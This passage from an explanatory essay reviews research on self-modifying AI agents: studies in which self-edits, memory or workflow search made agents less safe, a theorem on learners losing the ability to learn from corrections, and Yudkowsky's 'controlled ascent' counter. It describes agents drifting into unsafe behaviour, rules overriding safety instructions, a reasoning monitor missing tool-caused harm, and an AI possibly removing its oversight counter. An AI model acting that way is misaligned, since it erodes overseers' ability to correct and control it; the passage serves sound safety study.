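| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The AFlow result closely matches Yudkowsky's chess example. The search rewarded workflows for solving programming problems and never tested whether they refused harmful requests. The best workflow produced three answers and combined them, which looks harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer. When the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that most harmful changes would be blatant.

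Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent with a growing memory behaved safely until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The simulation used only ten test questions at each point, so the exact timing is uncertain.

The experiment on tools is weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. The study did not compare this with how safely they worked before they could make tools, so the result may mostly show that the models wrote careless code.

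In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that a model's recent history can undo what it learned in training. They trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then froze its weights. Over five rounds, the model worked on easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and a record of the results accumulated in its prompt. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. Skipping the tool made sense on the easy problems, but the model mistakenly did the same on the hard ones.

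*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, gave agents the records of a fictional person, including emails, bank details and medical appointments. Each agent could edit its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, but not its weights. It first did ordinary tasks and used the feedback to improve itself. The researchers then turned off editing and gave safety tests to both the agent and a copy that had never edited itself. The edited agents failed 316 of 720 tests, or 44 per cent, while the unedited copies failed none.

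That contrast greatly exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had looked for tests that the unedited agents passed and the edited ones failed. In a fairer comparison, covering all the tasks tried during the search, the edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the unedited ones failed 833 (24 per cent). Even these tasks came from a process designed to find failures, so neither figure estimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

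The edits were often useful in the tasks where agents first made them. One agent wrote a tool that hid personal details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Others turned a solution to one task into a rule for all future tasks, and that rule then overrode a safety instruction. Overall, self-editing raised the share of test tasks that agents completed from 36 to 47 per cent, so a developer who measured only completion would have approved the edits.

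These experiments measure behaviour over a few rounds, and none follows an AI's goals through hundreds of rewrites. An agent that refuses less often hasn't necessarily changed its goals. Where only memory or instructions changed, people could delete the new files and recover the old agent. Still, the results show that useful changes can make an agent less safe without anybody attacking it, and that the loss of safety can carry over to tasks unlike the ones that caused it.

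### Losing the ability to learn from corrections

An agent's changes to itself can also stop it learning from corrections, as when the mail sorter dropped its category for complaints. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this possibility with theorems instead of experiments in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, also known as "Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents".

Suppose the mail sorter learns to recognise complaints from 20 labelled letters. If it can use only simple rules, a rule that fits all 20 will probably work on new letters. But if it keeps adding more complicated kinds of rule because they fit the examples better, it will eventually be able to fit any 20 letters, even with random labels. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the rule will work on new letters. If somebody then corrects 20 of its mistakes, it can treat the corrections as 20 exceptions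 and learn nothing general.

The main theorem uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can fit however they are labeled. A self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from enough data only if all the rules it could reach by modifying itself, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because the combined set can still have an infinite one.

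The article proposes accepting a change only if the new version stays within a fixed limit on complexity and beats the old one by a clear margin on separate test data. For example, suppose the measured error rates could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points and the designers want a real improvement of at least 1 point. The new version's measured error must then be at least 5 points lower (2 × 2 + 1). If the old version's measured error is 20 per cent, its true error is at least 18 per cent. A new version with a measured error of 15 per cent has a true error of at most 17 per cent, so it is at least 1 point better.

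The guarantee applies to prediction rather than goals, and it assumes that future data will resemble past data. Large neural networks often learn well even though they are complex enough to fit random labels, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean that learning will fail. But the theorem is a reason to doubt plans to correct drift later, because by then the agent may learn little from the corrections. The two conditions also work only if the agent can't weaken them, so something has to protect the part that enforces them.

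### Controlled ascent

People also need time to find a mistake. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI's ability to improve itself very rapidly would depend on its computing power and its skill at rewriting code, not on how much its programmers had taught it about Friendliness, so they might still be working on its goals when rapid improvement began. He therefore proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI pauses its self-improvement so they can catch up.

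The simplest version is a counter that tracks how many improvements the program makes. Suppose a program like Eurisko normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour.

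He preferred to count improvements that nobody had reviewed, with a limit of 50,000. The programmers would reset the count by confirming that the system still looked sound. At the normal rate, a two-week holiday would add only 14,000. At the limit, the system would stop improving itself but keep running, and it would shut down only if the count reached 51,000.

Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a small number of very large improvements. The counter also doesn't detect mistakes. If 1 improvement in 1,000 damages the AI's goals, 50,000 unreviewed improvements will include about 50 that do, and a programmer could confirm that all is well without finding any of them.

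A mature AI could notice the counter and remove it, perhaps thinking it was a bug. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to have its own reason to stop, which was that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly. In his example, the AI values further growth at +1,000 below the limit, −100 above it and −10,000 once the count passes 51,000. The AI would keep the improvements it had already made and tell the programmers about any changes the counter had missed.

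Asking an AI to pause, like the rule against concealment, may have little effect if its goals have already drifted. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that fully understood why it should pause would probably be sound enough to improve safely at any speed. A pause would be most useful with a less mature AI that knows it could be wrong and is willing to trust the programmers' request. Even then, he expected the AI to accept only a temporary delay, and said he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

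One objection is that people may not need a special mechanism if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if an AI took two years, rather than a week, to improve itself enormously. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep its work secret for two years. Another commenter expected machines to take over the improvement work gradually, with people perhaps still reviewing the code afterwards.

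A slower process gives people more chances to intervene, but they have to be looking for the right problem. Anyone who tested only coding ability would have missed the gradual decline that Shao and colleagues measured. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's written reasoning and stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs. When the fault was in a tool, the monitor stopped only 55 per cent, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even though the tool was causing harm.
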